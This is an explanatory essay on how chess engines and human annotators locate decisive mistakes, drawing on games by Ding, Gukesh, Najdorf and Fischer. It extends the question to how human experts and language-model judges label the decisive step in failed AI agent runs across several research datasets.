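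A tablebase can confirm half of this verdict, that White is lost after the exchange of rooks, because only seven pieces remain. Before the exchange there were nine, too many for a complete table, so the claim that Ding still had a draw rests on engines and human analysis. Ahmed (2024), in *World Championship 2024 diaries Game 14*, reports that the grandmaster Sundararajan Kidambi regards White's position as a fortress. Ding could have kept the rook on f4 and moved the bishop back and forth along its long diagonal. If Black exchanged bishops on e4, White's rook would take the pawn on g4 and get back in time to draw.

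The defence was harder than the level score suggests, because a sensible-looking retreat could also have lost. The Spectator Australia gives the line 55.Rf1 Bb3 56.Bc6 Bc2 57.Ra1 Be4, which wins for Black. Black again offers to exchange bishops on e4, but White's rook has left the fourth rank and no longer attacks the g4 pawn.

Kidambi looks for the cause much earlier. He marks 26.a4, which led to the pawn-down ending, as dubious and very puzzling, because 26.Rd4 would have kept the position equal without risk. He thinks Ding was too eager for a draw, and he also criticises 19.cxb5, an earlier step towards simplification. He cites former champion Magnus Carlsen's suggestion that 38.g4 would have made the draw easier. With best play, the game was still a draw after each of these decisions.

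Lichess' *WCC 2024 Round 14* (2024) defends 26.a4. With time trouble approaching, an engine move such as 26.Rd3 could have complicated the game, and a player with good technique might reasonably prefer a slightly worse ending that he knew how to hold. But Lichess warns that anyone who replays the game with an engine would be "under the false impression that Ding always had the draw in hand".

Kidambi and Lichess could agree on every engine score and still disagree about 26.a4, because they are arguing about how often grandmasters go wrong in each kind of position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender in the ending has a 1% chance of making a losing error on each move. Over the 29 moves from move 27 to move 55, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. If the risk in the equal middlegame was only 0.5% per move, the chance over the same number of moves is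 13.5%, so 26.a4 added almost 12 percentage points to Ding's risk of losing. An engine would show no drop in evaluation at move 26 and the whole drop at move 55. If the middlegame was riskier than the ending, 26.a4 was a good decision that happened to end badly.

Even the final blunder, 55.Rf2, decided the game only because Gukesh found the right reply. According to FIDE, he said he did not see at first that he was winning. If he had kept the rooks on, 55.Rf2 might have been just another error that went unpunished.

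### How defenders of engine analysis can reply

Deeper search is the obvious remedy for the horizon effect, and it would have put the blame on the right move in the invented game with the trapped bishop. It would not settle the argument about 26.a4, since a perfect engine would presumably evaluate both the ending and the middlegame as drawn. Deeper search also turns up more refutations that no human would find.

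Weakening the engine by shortening its search does not solve this either, because the extra mistakes it makes are different from the ones people make. In tests for *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, versions of Stockfish limited to search depths from 1 to 15 predicted 33% to 41% of the moves that Lichess players made. The strongest versions were best at predicting even weak players' moves.

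Converting scores into win probabilities fitted to human games solves part of the problem, but a single curve gives every position with the same score the same probability. A dead draw and a long defence a pawn down may both be scored at 0.00 and so both get a probability of 50%. Keren's figures suggest that separate curves for different ratings and stages of the game would help, but these would still not account for how difficult each position was.

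A network trained to predict human blunders can identify level positions that are dangerous, which an engine score cannot do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, nine neural networks each trained on 12 million games between Lichess players of similar rating. At their best, the networks predicted between 51% and 53% of human moves. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On a test set of 18 million moves, half of them blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given the ratings, clock times and engine score. Predicting whether more than a tenth of all players would blunder in a common position was easier, with an accuracy of 76.9%.

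Later models predict human moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which uses both players' ratings and the seven preceding positions. In a test on fast online games, it matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2, and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best. The test left out positions in which a player was short of time, but information about time can improve predictions. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that adding it to a smaller model that already used the previous moves raised accuracy from 52.9% to 55.2%, although on a different set of games.

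A model that predicts moves accurately can still estimate fault poorly. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy, the usual measure, ignores the natural variety in human decisions. If 90% of players would find the right move and 10% would lose at once, a model that always predicts the right move is 90% accurate, but an analyst needs to know about the other 10%. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically predicts too few blunders, because blunders are rare and count for little in training, and considers this a weakness of all earlier models of human play. Otter also learned little about predicting a game's result from a single position.

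To settle the argument about 26.a4, a model would have to estimate how often a world-class player in a slow game, with time trouble approaching, loses each type of position, but most of the training games are fast online games between amateurs. Maia4All, a version of Maia that adapts to individual players, could bring the predictions closer to Ding's style, but it would still have to assign a realistic probability to a rare error like 55.Rf2.

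## How human chess annotators differ from engines

The critics and defenders of Ding's 26.a4 were annotators, people who go through a finished game and write notes on its moves. They can judge whether a decision made sense for that player, in that match, with that much time on the clock. But they overlook tactics that an engine finds at once, and they nearly always know who won before they start.

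### What an annotation adds to a score

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" because they play superhuman chess without explaining their moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) treats an explanation as a comparison that identifies what becomes true after one move but not after the alternative. An engine's evaluation shows only which of the two moves is better, and by how much.

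In one position that Hebbar and colleagues use as an example, Black gives check with the queen on h4. White's king has to go to g1, and Black then gives up a rook on g2 with another check, which clears the diagonal to White's undefended queen. One comment on the queen check gave this sequence. Another made individually defensible claims but described a mating attack and left out how Black wins the queen. In both comments, as in the engine's evaluation, the move is good, but only the first comment would help a player find such a move.

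The same study measured how much access to an engine helps with this. The researchers extracted the points that experts had made in their notes on 125 positions, from a classic textbook and an online study of the 2026 Candidates tournaments. GPT-5.4's comments covered 45% of these points without chess tools and 44% with them, although the tools enabled it to recognise every bad move. Other models gained more from the tools, with coverage rising from 45% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 30% to 53% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Engine output can therefore help a commentator find the important points, but a commentator can judge a move correctly and still miss them.

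Annotations can also record what a player was thinking. Miguel Najdorf, a leading Argentine grandmaster, wrote notes on his two games against Bobby Fischer at Santa Monica in 1966. According to simaginfan's *Najdorf vs. Fischer. Two Brilliant Games, Wonderful Annotations, and Some Thoughts*, the notes contain almost no analysis but a lot about the ideas behind the moves. In a note on turning down a known draw by repetition, Najdorf remarks that a draw was all Black had to look forward to. An engine could show how declining the draw changed the evaluation, but not why he declined it.

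A good note also teaches something that applies to other games. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, collected 1,164 sentences from Edward Lasker's 1918 textbook *Chess Strategy*. In one, Lasker explains that a knight capture fails because White replies by taking on c6, which leaves the knight unprotected and wins two pieces for a rook. His explanation helps readers watch for the same pattern in their own games, while knowing how many centipawns the capture loses would not.

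All this assumes the annotator is right. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) warns that a language model's fluent explanation may be wrong, or may have nothing to do with how the model chose the move. People who annotate other people's games face the same difficulty, because they must guess the players' reasons. Players who annotate their own games know more about their reasons but may want to look good.

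### Annotation signs

Annotators condense their verdicts into signs. The key in Smyslov, Tahl and colleagues (1992), in *Bobby Fischer*, a collection of Fischer's games, gives the usual meanings:

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| !! | An excellent move |
| ! | A good move |
| !? | A move deserving attention |
| ?! | A dubious move |
| ? | A bad move |
| ?? | A blunder |

The book also has signs for positions, ranging from equality to a decisive advantage. One means that the position is unclear, and another means that a player has compensation for lost material. An engine gives only a number in both cases.

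Annotators do not use the signs as a fixed scale. In Fischer's 1956 win over Donald Byrne, ChessBase's *The game that shook the world* gives 11...Na4 two exclamation marks, while the grandmaster Reuben Fine gave it three. CoachJKane, in *Stockfish On The Classics*, marks a notorious bishop move by Fischer with both two question marks and two exclamation marks. Researchers can misread the signs, too. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) takes "!?" to mean an inaccurate move, which is closer to the usual meaning of "?!", so a move that an annotator finds interesting would count as a small error.

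Miranda and colleagues' 2025 article in the *International Journal of Computer Science in Sport* traces a shift in how chess mistakes are identified, from an expert's personal assessment to measurement by software. Their own study of under-8 games combines the two. Stockfish identified the 932 errors, and an expert then classified each one, for example as an undefended piece or a missed checkmate. To check the classifications, a second expert classified 94 of the errors. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was above 0.91 on all but one of the items. This reflects agreement only on how to classify the errors, because Stockfish had already identified them.

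People can still make mistakes when software does the measuring. For example, the article equates a loss of 0.5 centipawns with half a pawn, which is 50 centipawns.

### Najdorf against Fischer, 1966

Najdorf had White in the first of the two Santa Monica games. On move 30 Fischer put his knight on d6, Najdorf captured it with his own knight, and Fischer resigned. He was a piece down and could not safely recapture. After 31...Qxd6 32.Nxb7 Rxb7 33.Qc8+, White's queen attacks both the king and the rook on b7, and wins the rook.

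The Independent's *Chess*, a column written after Najdorf's death in 1997, says that Najdorf took control with 16.a4 and 21.e5 and was already winning when Fischer blundered with 30...Nd6. Edmar Mednis, an American grandmaster who wrote a book about Fischer's defeats, also placed the decisive error before move 30. Someone who looked only at the end of the game would name 30...Nd6 as the losing move.

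The column also explains what was new about Najdorf's play, which a list of scores would not show. Fischer had left a pawn on b5 that White could take. According to the theory of the time, taking it gave Black a good game, because Black could win the material back with a queen check. Najdorf showed that White could leave the pawn alone and undermine it later with 16.a4.

The position partly supports the column and Mednis. Material was level before Fischer's 30th move, but Najdorf's queen had just attacked the pawn on f4. Fischer, playing Black, had no sound way to defend it and was going to lose at least a pawn. That does not prove that the game was already lost. Mednis wrote long before engines could have checked his verdict, and the column cites no engine analysis, so neither establishes where the result changed.

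If the column is right, 30...Nd6 was not a blunder by the exact rule, because Black was already lost. If the game was also still level before 16.a4, the decisive mistake must have been one of Fischer's moves between 16 and 29, since good moves alone cannot win a drawn position. The column shows how Najdorf won and gives two of his moves exclamation marks, but it gives none of Fischer's moves a question mark and does not identify where he could have saved the game.

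An engine review would flag Black's last move, 30...Nd6, in any case, but its severity rating would depend on how much had already gone wrong. To take invented scores, suppose the move raised White's advantage to +700 centipawns. If White had been at +350, the Lichess formula gives a loss of 14.5 points of Win%, a mistake by the lower thresholds that the site appears to use. If White had been at +150, the loss would be 29 points, a clear blunder.

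### Judging a move by what happened next

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor operated on a man with a heart condition, although 8% of patients died from the operation. The man survived in one version and died in the other, but the doctor knew the same things in both. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated the decision nearly a point higher when the man survived.

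Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, people asked to answer as they would have without knowing the result still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

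Neither study involved chess, but chess annotators face similar risks. The same sacrifice may seem brave if the player won and reckless if the player lost. The refutation of 30...Nd6, which Fischer missed, may seem obvious to a reader who has just played through it.

The students already had all the information they needed to judge the doctor's decision, so the patient's death gave them no further evidence about it. A lost game is different, because a loss from a level position shows that the loser made at least one decisive mistake, and an annotator can reasonably look for it. The annotator shows outcome bias by marking a particular move down because of the loss, without finding anything on the board to justify it. Researchers could measure this bias directly by giving annotators the same thirty moves with different endings and comparing the signs they award.

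Fischer's most famous bishop move shows how hard the bias is to identify in a real game. In the first game of the 1972 world championship, he took a pawn on h2 with his bishop at move 29, in a quiet position. Boris Spassky trapped the bishop and won. Analysts argued for decades about whether the capture lost the game. CoachJKane reports that, according to Stockfish, Fischer could still have drawn for several moves afterward. The losing move was 39...f5, ten moves later. With 39...e5, he could have captured all but one of White's pawns and set up a fortress.

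Knowing that Fischer lost may have encouraged analysts to blame the bishop capture, which is far more memorable than a pawn move. But they also had a sound reason to criticise it, because Fischer gave up a quiet position for one in which he had to defend accurately with less material. Like Ding's 26.a4, the capture kept the draw but was a poor practical decision.

The same game shows that even the best annotators miss things. Garry Kasparov and Jan Timman, among others, recommended 36.Kg4 for White instead of Spassky's 36.a4, but Stockfish found a way for Black to draw against 36.Kg4. Someone who relied on their notes would have thought White had a second way to win.

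Annotators also like to organise a game around one idea, usually the winner's. In his 1992 book on Fischer, Agur gave two exclamation marks to 15.Nc1, from Fischer's 1968 win against Czerniak, and called the plan behind it a good example of genius. *Fischer v Czerniak, Netanya, 1968* contrasts this with Hübner's analysis. Hübner mildly criticised 15.Nc1 and preferred 15.h3. He found that Black could have roughly equalised on the next move, and he singled out Black's 17...exd4 as a bad mistake. If Hübner is right, Fischer's plan succeeded largely because his opponent made mistakes.

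Researchers who use an engine are still subject to outcome effects if they define decisive mistakes by their consequences, as Miranda and colleagues do. Of the errors that would have taken more than five moves to punish, or an indefinite number, 98% did not count as decisive. The researchers conclude that short-term calculation errors, not strategic ones, lose games at this level. That is plausible for young children, but the definition makes this finding more likely. After a slow strategic error, both players have time to make other mistakes, and one of those may be counted as decisive instead.

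### Comparing comments with engine verdicts

The evaluation by Hebbar and colleagues does not measure how often good annotators and engines disagree about the same moves. It compares the stance of a comment with an engine's label, but only for comments by language models. The researchers rejected human annotations that contradicted the engine before they compiled their reference set, so the remaining annotations cannot show how often people disagree with it.

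They do report that human annotators "routinely disagree with the engine" when a move loses between 10 and 20 points of Win%, often for sound practical reasons. This is one reason they exclude the 60 positions in that range. They give no figure for the disagreement and do not examine which side was right.

Their check on human raters shows that people also disagree with each other, even with engine analysis on the screen. Four club-strength players judged 50 claims from the models' comments, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 73% to 91% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's measure to more than two raters, was only 0.285. That figure partly reflects the choice of claims, since the researchers deliberately included many that their automated judge had marked as wrong, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other.

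Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro labelled each relevant sentence in Lasker's textbook by whether he thought a move was good or bad for the player. Their best language model predicted these labels with an F1 score of 68%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The score measures how well the model recovered Lasker's opinions, not whether they were correct.

*SentiMATE* (2019) uses people's opinions of moves to choose moves. The researchers labelled the sentiment of comments on 2,090 moves, trained a model to recognise sentiment in a larger collection, and built a chess program that favours the kinds of moves people praise. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro report that a program of this type won 81% of 100 games against a player that moves at random and an engine called DeepChess. This suggests that praise contains some information about how strong a move is, but the test was not demanding,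 since one opponent moved at random.

Brilliant moves provide the clearest evidence that annotators judge something other than strength. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked with two exclamation marks and about 6,000 that users had marked as good or with another non-negative sign. They then tried to predict which moves had the double mark, in a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from a strong engine's estimates of the winning chances before and after the move were right 61% of the time. A neural network reached 79% when it also used the shape of the engine's search, such as the number of promising continuations, and the output of Maia, the engine trained on human games.

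Brilliant moves tended to look poor in a very short search and to improve as the engine examined more positions. Maia, playing at a rating of about 1900, still underestimated them. When the researchers lowered Maia's evaluation of a move, the network's brilliance score for that move rose by only about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The users seem to have rewarded moves for being hard to find as well as strong.

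The annotators were anonymous users of popular Lichess studies, and experts may have different tastes. Lichess users can also switch on an engine while they annotate, so some of the marks may reflect its evaluations. The research covers only praise, but annotators may well treat errors the same way and criticise an obvious oversight more harshly than an equally damaging mistake that was hard to avoid.

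### Types of disagreement

Annotators and engines can disagree about a game in several ways, and they need different evidence to resolve them:

- They may disagree about location. Critics of Fischer's play in 1972 pointed to move 29, while Stockfish points to move 39. If both are looking for the move that changed the result, deeper analysis can settle the matter. If the annotator is looking for the decision that created the difficulties, both answers may be right.
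- They may agree on the move but not on its severity. Fischer's 30...Nd6 ended the game at once, but it changed nothing by the exact rule if he was already lost. Here they need to agree on a scale, and on whether it should take account of how hard the mistake was to avoid.
- They may disagree about whether there was a mistake at all. On Lichess, an annotator gives two exclamation marks to 19.exf6, a celebrated move by Mikhail Tal at the Varna Olympiad, while acknowledging that it was not objectively the best. He describes a queen retreat to b3 as more prosaic but apparently much better for White. An engine would record 19.exf6 as a loss of value, and more computing power would not change the annotator's mind, because he has already accepted that verdict and admires the move anyway.

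## How people label the decisive step in an agent's run

People who label failed agent runs usually have to name exactly one decisive step, whereas a chess annotator can mark several moves in a game as mistakes, or none. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that several later datasets use. They define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

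### What happens after the correction?

Let τ be the trajectory of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The definition covers teams of agents that take turns, so an error has both an agent i and a step t. To test it, replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one and leave everything before it unchanged. If τ′ is the new trajectory, then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

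The decisive step is the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) is 1.

The answer depends on how τ′ continues after step t. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which suggests ideal play from then on. But we could also keep the later actions as recorded, or let the same agent continue from there by itself.

These options give different answers for the invented run on the membership file. The agent misread day-first dates as month-first (step 2), wrote a script that blanked any date it could not interpret (step 4) and overwrote the only copy of the file (step 6). The percentages below are also invented.

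| Correction | Ideal later steps | Recorded later steps | The agent's own later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: reads the notes correctly | Succeeds | Fails, because step 4 still writes the month-first script | Succeeds 80% of the time |
| Step 4: writes a script that reads the day first | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the run ends when the test passes at step 7 | Succeeds 70% of the time |
| Step 6: copies the file before running the script | Succeeds | Fails, because step 8 still hands in the damaged file | Succeeds 60% of the time |

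If the later steps stay as recorded, only step 4 is decisive. If the later steps are ideal, all three qualify and the label goes to step 2. If the agent generates the later steps itself, the result is a probability, so someone has to decide how often the corrected run must succeed. Step 2 gets the label at a threshold of 50%, but no step is decisive at 90%.

Ideal play makes the test very easy to pass. If the goal was still within reach before a step, some action at that step, followed by ideal play, achieves it, so every mistake up to and including the one that put the goal out of reach passes the test. Suppose the agent had begun by opening the wrong folder, noticed and gone back. Correcting that detour and continuing with ideal play also leads to success, so the formula makes it the decisive step because it came first, although it had nothing to do with the missing dates. If an agent stops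 while the goal is still within reach, as in most of the failed customer-service runs described earlier, every mistake in the run passes.

Later definitions still have this problem. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) requires only that some alternative action at the step would have led to a successful run. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allows the rest of the run to "unfold correctly" and tells annotators they don't need to carry out the correction.

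In practice, annotators set aside mistakes that the agent repaired or that did no harm, and mark the earliest one left. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the decisive step as the earliest one that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run.

Labelling the decisive step takes a lot of judgement. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for every error in 50 failed runs, who found 7.6 per run on average. The agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not decisive. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but affected nothing. The annotators agreed only moderately on which steps contained errors (Fleiss' kappa 0.538) and less on what became of those errors (0.378). They have to decide what became of each error to find the earliest unrepaired one.

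A real label shows how much practice can differ from the formula. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a run in which a team of agents planned a trip with a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, one agent recorded five places to stay and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. The team chose the place recorded at step 74, which cost $317 a night. Two nights cost $634, and $596 for flights brought the total to $1,230.

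The human label is step 73, where the agent recorded a different property. Correcting that record alone would not have changed the plan. The official evaluation did not check the budget and failed the plan for other reasons, so the plan might still have failed with all five prices corrected. Step 73 is a reasonable answer to where the price error began, but nobody has shown that it satisfies the formula.

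### How three experts labelled 184 failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents that produced 58 of the runs. The questions are practical and often require searching the web. The automatically assembled teams took at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One took up to 130.

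Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds. First, they divided the runs equally, and each expert named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of their runs, wrote down the reason and noted any uncertainty. All three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they reopened any that seemed inconsistent.

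The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, although most runs had ten steps or fewer. To judge one web search, an annotator may have to visit the same sites and check whether the information was there. The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. Only one expert labeled each run in the first round, so that round doesn't show how often two people working independently would have picked the same step.

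Their written guideline also departs from the formula. Under the guideline, annotators first choose the responsible agent, then the step, with "some subjectivity" allowed. If several agents made mistakes, annotators choose the one that made the most serious mistake. Suppose one agent looks up a wrong date at step 3 and another deletes the team's results at step 8. Assuming ideal later steps, the formula selects step 3. An annotator who considers the deletion more serious has to choose the second agent, and therefore step 8.

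The guideline requires annotators to name a culprit even when no agent made an obvious mistake. But an agent, unlike a chess player, can fail because the task or its scoring is faulty. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled 204 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. They attributed ten of the failures to a faulty task description or scoring rule, but still marked a step in each of those runs, even though correcting it might not have helped. Annotators also know that every run failed, so they can have the same hindsight bias as chess annotators.

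Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out another weakness of Who&When. Its logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full prompts and messages it received. If an agent passes on a wrong figure, a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent invented it or was given it. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the 184 failures cannot be reliably attributed from these logs.

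Their own dataset, TraceElephant, includes the missing inputs for 220 failed runs. It also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. This is the best-play standard, but Chen and colleagues combine it with a rule about responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, the label goes to the checker.

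Zhang, Feng and colleagues use the opposite rule. If a checker misses an error, the decisive step is still the one that introduced it. Two annotators, each correctly following one of these rules, would therefore blame different agents for the same failure. The checker's miss may not make failure inevitable either, since another agent could still notice the mistake.

### How often do annotators agree?

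The table shows how often annotators chose the same step before they discussed their labels. Two people rarely pick the same step of a long run by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is close to the plain percentage of matching labels. For the customer-service runs in TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues' dataset, kappa is 0.91 and 91.2% of labels match. RootSE is a set of failed coding runs that Wang and colleagues labelled.

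| Dataset | Failed runs | Average steps | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29 | Kappa 0.91 |
| CUADebug | 204 | Limit of 50 for most runs | 85.8% identical |
| RootSE | 102 | 52 | Kappa 0.78 |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 86 | 120 | Kappa 0.674 |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 20 to 29 model calls in two of three systems | Alpha 0.64 |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, of which 294 supplied the agreement figure | 156 | 40.3% identical |

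Run length explains part of the variation in agreement. In TrajErrBench, annotators from the same pool agreed much less on runs of 120 steps than on runs of 29. The longer runs also involve code, which may be harder to check than a customer-service conversation. Agreement in TraceElephant is low even though its runs are fairly short, perhaps because annotators had to judge whether a failure was inevitable and whose job it was to prevent it. Its alpha is a related measure that can count near misses as partial agreement, so it is only roughly comparable.

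The disagreements in LongRCA Bench are large. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels, each pair for the same run, and in 38.1% of the pairs the two labels were more than 20 steps apart. Only 31 of the 185 pairs that differed were within five steps. So the annotators were mostly blaming different errors rather than disagreeing about where the same error began. They chose the same step 59% of the time when they named the same agent, compared with 3.8% when they named different agents, in which case the typical gap was 42 steps.

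Training may help annotators agree. In a practice round on 100 runs, only 24.7% of the pairs matched. The researchers then improved how annotators searched long records but kept the same definition. Agreement then rose, though the later runs may also have been easier, so practice may not explain the whole gain. The annotators were 22 students, whereas RootSE's two main annotators had helped write their guideline. A small team that has worked out its rules together will probably agree more often than a large group that is given them.

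### Removing hard cases and showing drafts

Some of the higher figures come from sets that exclude difficult runs. For RootSE, Wang and colleagues started with 500 coding runs. They removed those with ambiguous task descriptions, which left 412, and those whose tests checked unstated requirements, which left 364. Then they kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may have several causes. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per run, but it means the kappa of 0.78 applies only to failures that probably had a single cause. Engineers may also have to explain failures with several causes.

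For the coding half of TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues had three annotators label 110 runs and kept the 86 on which at least two agreed. They calculated kappa only for those 86, where pairs of annotators chose the same step 66.7% of the time. No two annotators agreed on the 24 discarded runs, so pairwise agreement across all 110 is 0.667 × 86 / 110, or 52%. The 66.7% figure also implies that all three annotators agreed on about 43 runs.

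Together with the 40.3% from LongRCA Bench, this suggests that two people who read the same long run choose the same step about half the time or less. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed, for reasons that included unresolved ambiguity, and the TrajErrBench annotators had help from language models.

That help was a set of draft labels from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model proposed a decisive step using the full task specification and details of what had failed, and the annotators saw all three proposals. The table shows how often the final human label matched each model's draft.

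| Model | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

The annotators did not follow any one model throughout. But having three suggestions greatly narrows the choice of step in a 120-step run, and annotators who see the same suggestions are more likely to agree with each other. When a label matches a model's suggestion, the annotator may have followed the model, or both may have found the same obvious error. The researchers could have tested this by having a second group label the same runs without seeing the suggestions.

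The 85.8% for CUADebug has a similar weakness. Two members of the research team labelled each run separately, but both could see the step that the team's own diagnostic tool had proposed. The tool's measured results matched at most 29% of the human labels on the largest group of runs, so if its proposals were equally inaccurate, the annotators can't have accepted most of them. Seeing the same proposal could still have led them to agree on doubtful cases. For LongRCA Bench, a model only summarised what happened in each part of a run and was not instructed to judge the cause. Annotators may have agreed less often there partly because they had no shared suggestion.

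### Correcting the labelled step

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues tested some of their labels by changing the runs. For each of 30 runs chosen at random from the 102, the annotators replaced the labelled step without consulting the reference solution. If the agent had misunderstood the problem, they wrote a corrected diagnosis or plan, and if it had made a faulty edit, they corrected the code. They kept everything before that step and let the agent continue from there under the same settings. All 30 runs succeeded.

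This is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion because it shows that the agent itself, not just an ideal player, could still have saved the task at the labelled step. All 30 attempts succeeded, so the success rate for such corrections across the whole dataset is very likely above 90%.

However, the check has no comparison group in which the agent resumed from the same points without a correction. Some of the runs might have succeeded anyway, by chance. If the agent would have solved half of the tasks on a second try, the corrections account for only about 15 of the 30 successes.

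The check also does not show that the labelled step is the earliest decisive one, or the only one. A correction written by someone who has studied the failed run contains information the agent lacked. Suppose the annotator writes that the bug is in the code that reads the file, not the code that displays it. That advice would probably have helped just as much five steps earlier, and perhaps five steps later. The researchers could have singled out the labelled step only if they had given the same advice at other steps and found that it didn't help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove a unique cause, and conclude only that the labelled step lies on a causal path to the failure.

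Desktop agents benefited much less from a similar intervention. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 one step before the step a human annotator had labeled. With only a record of the earlier attempt, the agent completed 13.9% of the tasks. When it also received the annotator's diagnosis and suggested correction, it completed 31.9%.

One difference is that this agent had to carry out the correction itself, while the RootSE annotators wrote the corrected step for the agent. An agent can also avoid the original error and then make a new one. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they replayed corrected runs. They judged each correction by the next three steps, because even a good correction might not save a long run. Nearly all the labeled steps in the desktop runs could be decisive if the later steps were ideal, but most of the corrections were not enough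 when the agent took the later steps itself.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried giving the agent the human diagnosis without returning it to the labelled step. The agent continued from the end of its failed 50-step run, and the diagnosis raised its success rate from 12.5% to 29.2%. This was almost as high as the 31.9% it achieved after returning to the labelled step, although continuing took about twice as many steps on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what had gone wrong rather than from restarting at the right place. The same may be true of the 30 successes in RootSE, where the agent received the correction and the restart together.

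## How well language models find the labelled step

The experts who labelled Who&When spent about 27 minutes on each failed run. That is too slow for anyone running agents on a large scale, so researchers use a language model as the judge instead. They score the judge by how often it names the exact step the experts labelled.

### Three ways to ask

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built Who&When, tried three ways to prompt a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and picks the step with the decisive mistake. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the decisive mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the log it judges to contain the mistake and keeps halving that part until one step is left.

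The all-at-once judge is given the whole run, including how it ended, but has to pick one step out of a text that may be very long. The step-by-step judge, like a commentator on a live chess game, has to assess each step before seeing its consequences, and a single false alarm ends its search. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the labelled mistake is at step 15, it gets that far in only 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of runs. Binary search needs only seven questions for a run of 128 steps, but the judge cannot undo a wrong answer. If it picks the correct half 90% of the time, it ends at the right step in 0.9⁷, or 48%, of runs.

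In 2025, even the best reasoning models named the exact step in fewer than 15% of the runs, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). More recent models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on Who&When, whose short runs have at most 10 steps and whose long runs have up to 130.

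| Judge | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The paper does not give the number of test runs, but every percentage fits 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the dataset. If that is right, each long run counts for 3.6 percentage points, and the best judge on long runs, Opus 4.8, got only four more right than the worst, GPT-5.6 Sol (11 against 7). Their 95% confidence intervals would then be 24% to 58% and 13% to 43%. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank the five models, but they do show that the models are far ahead of the judges of 2025.

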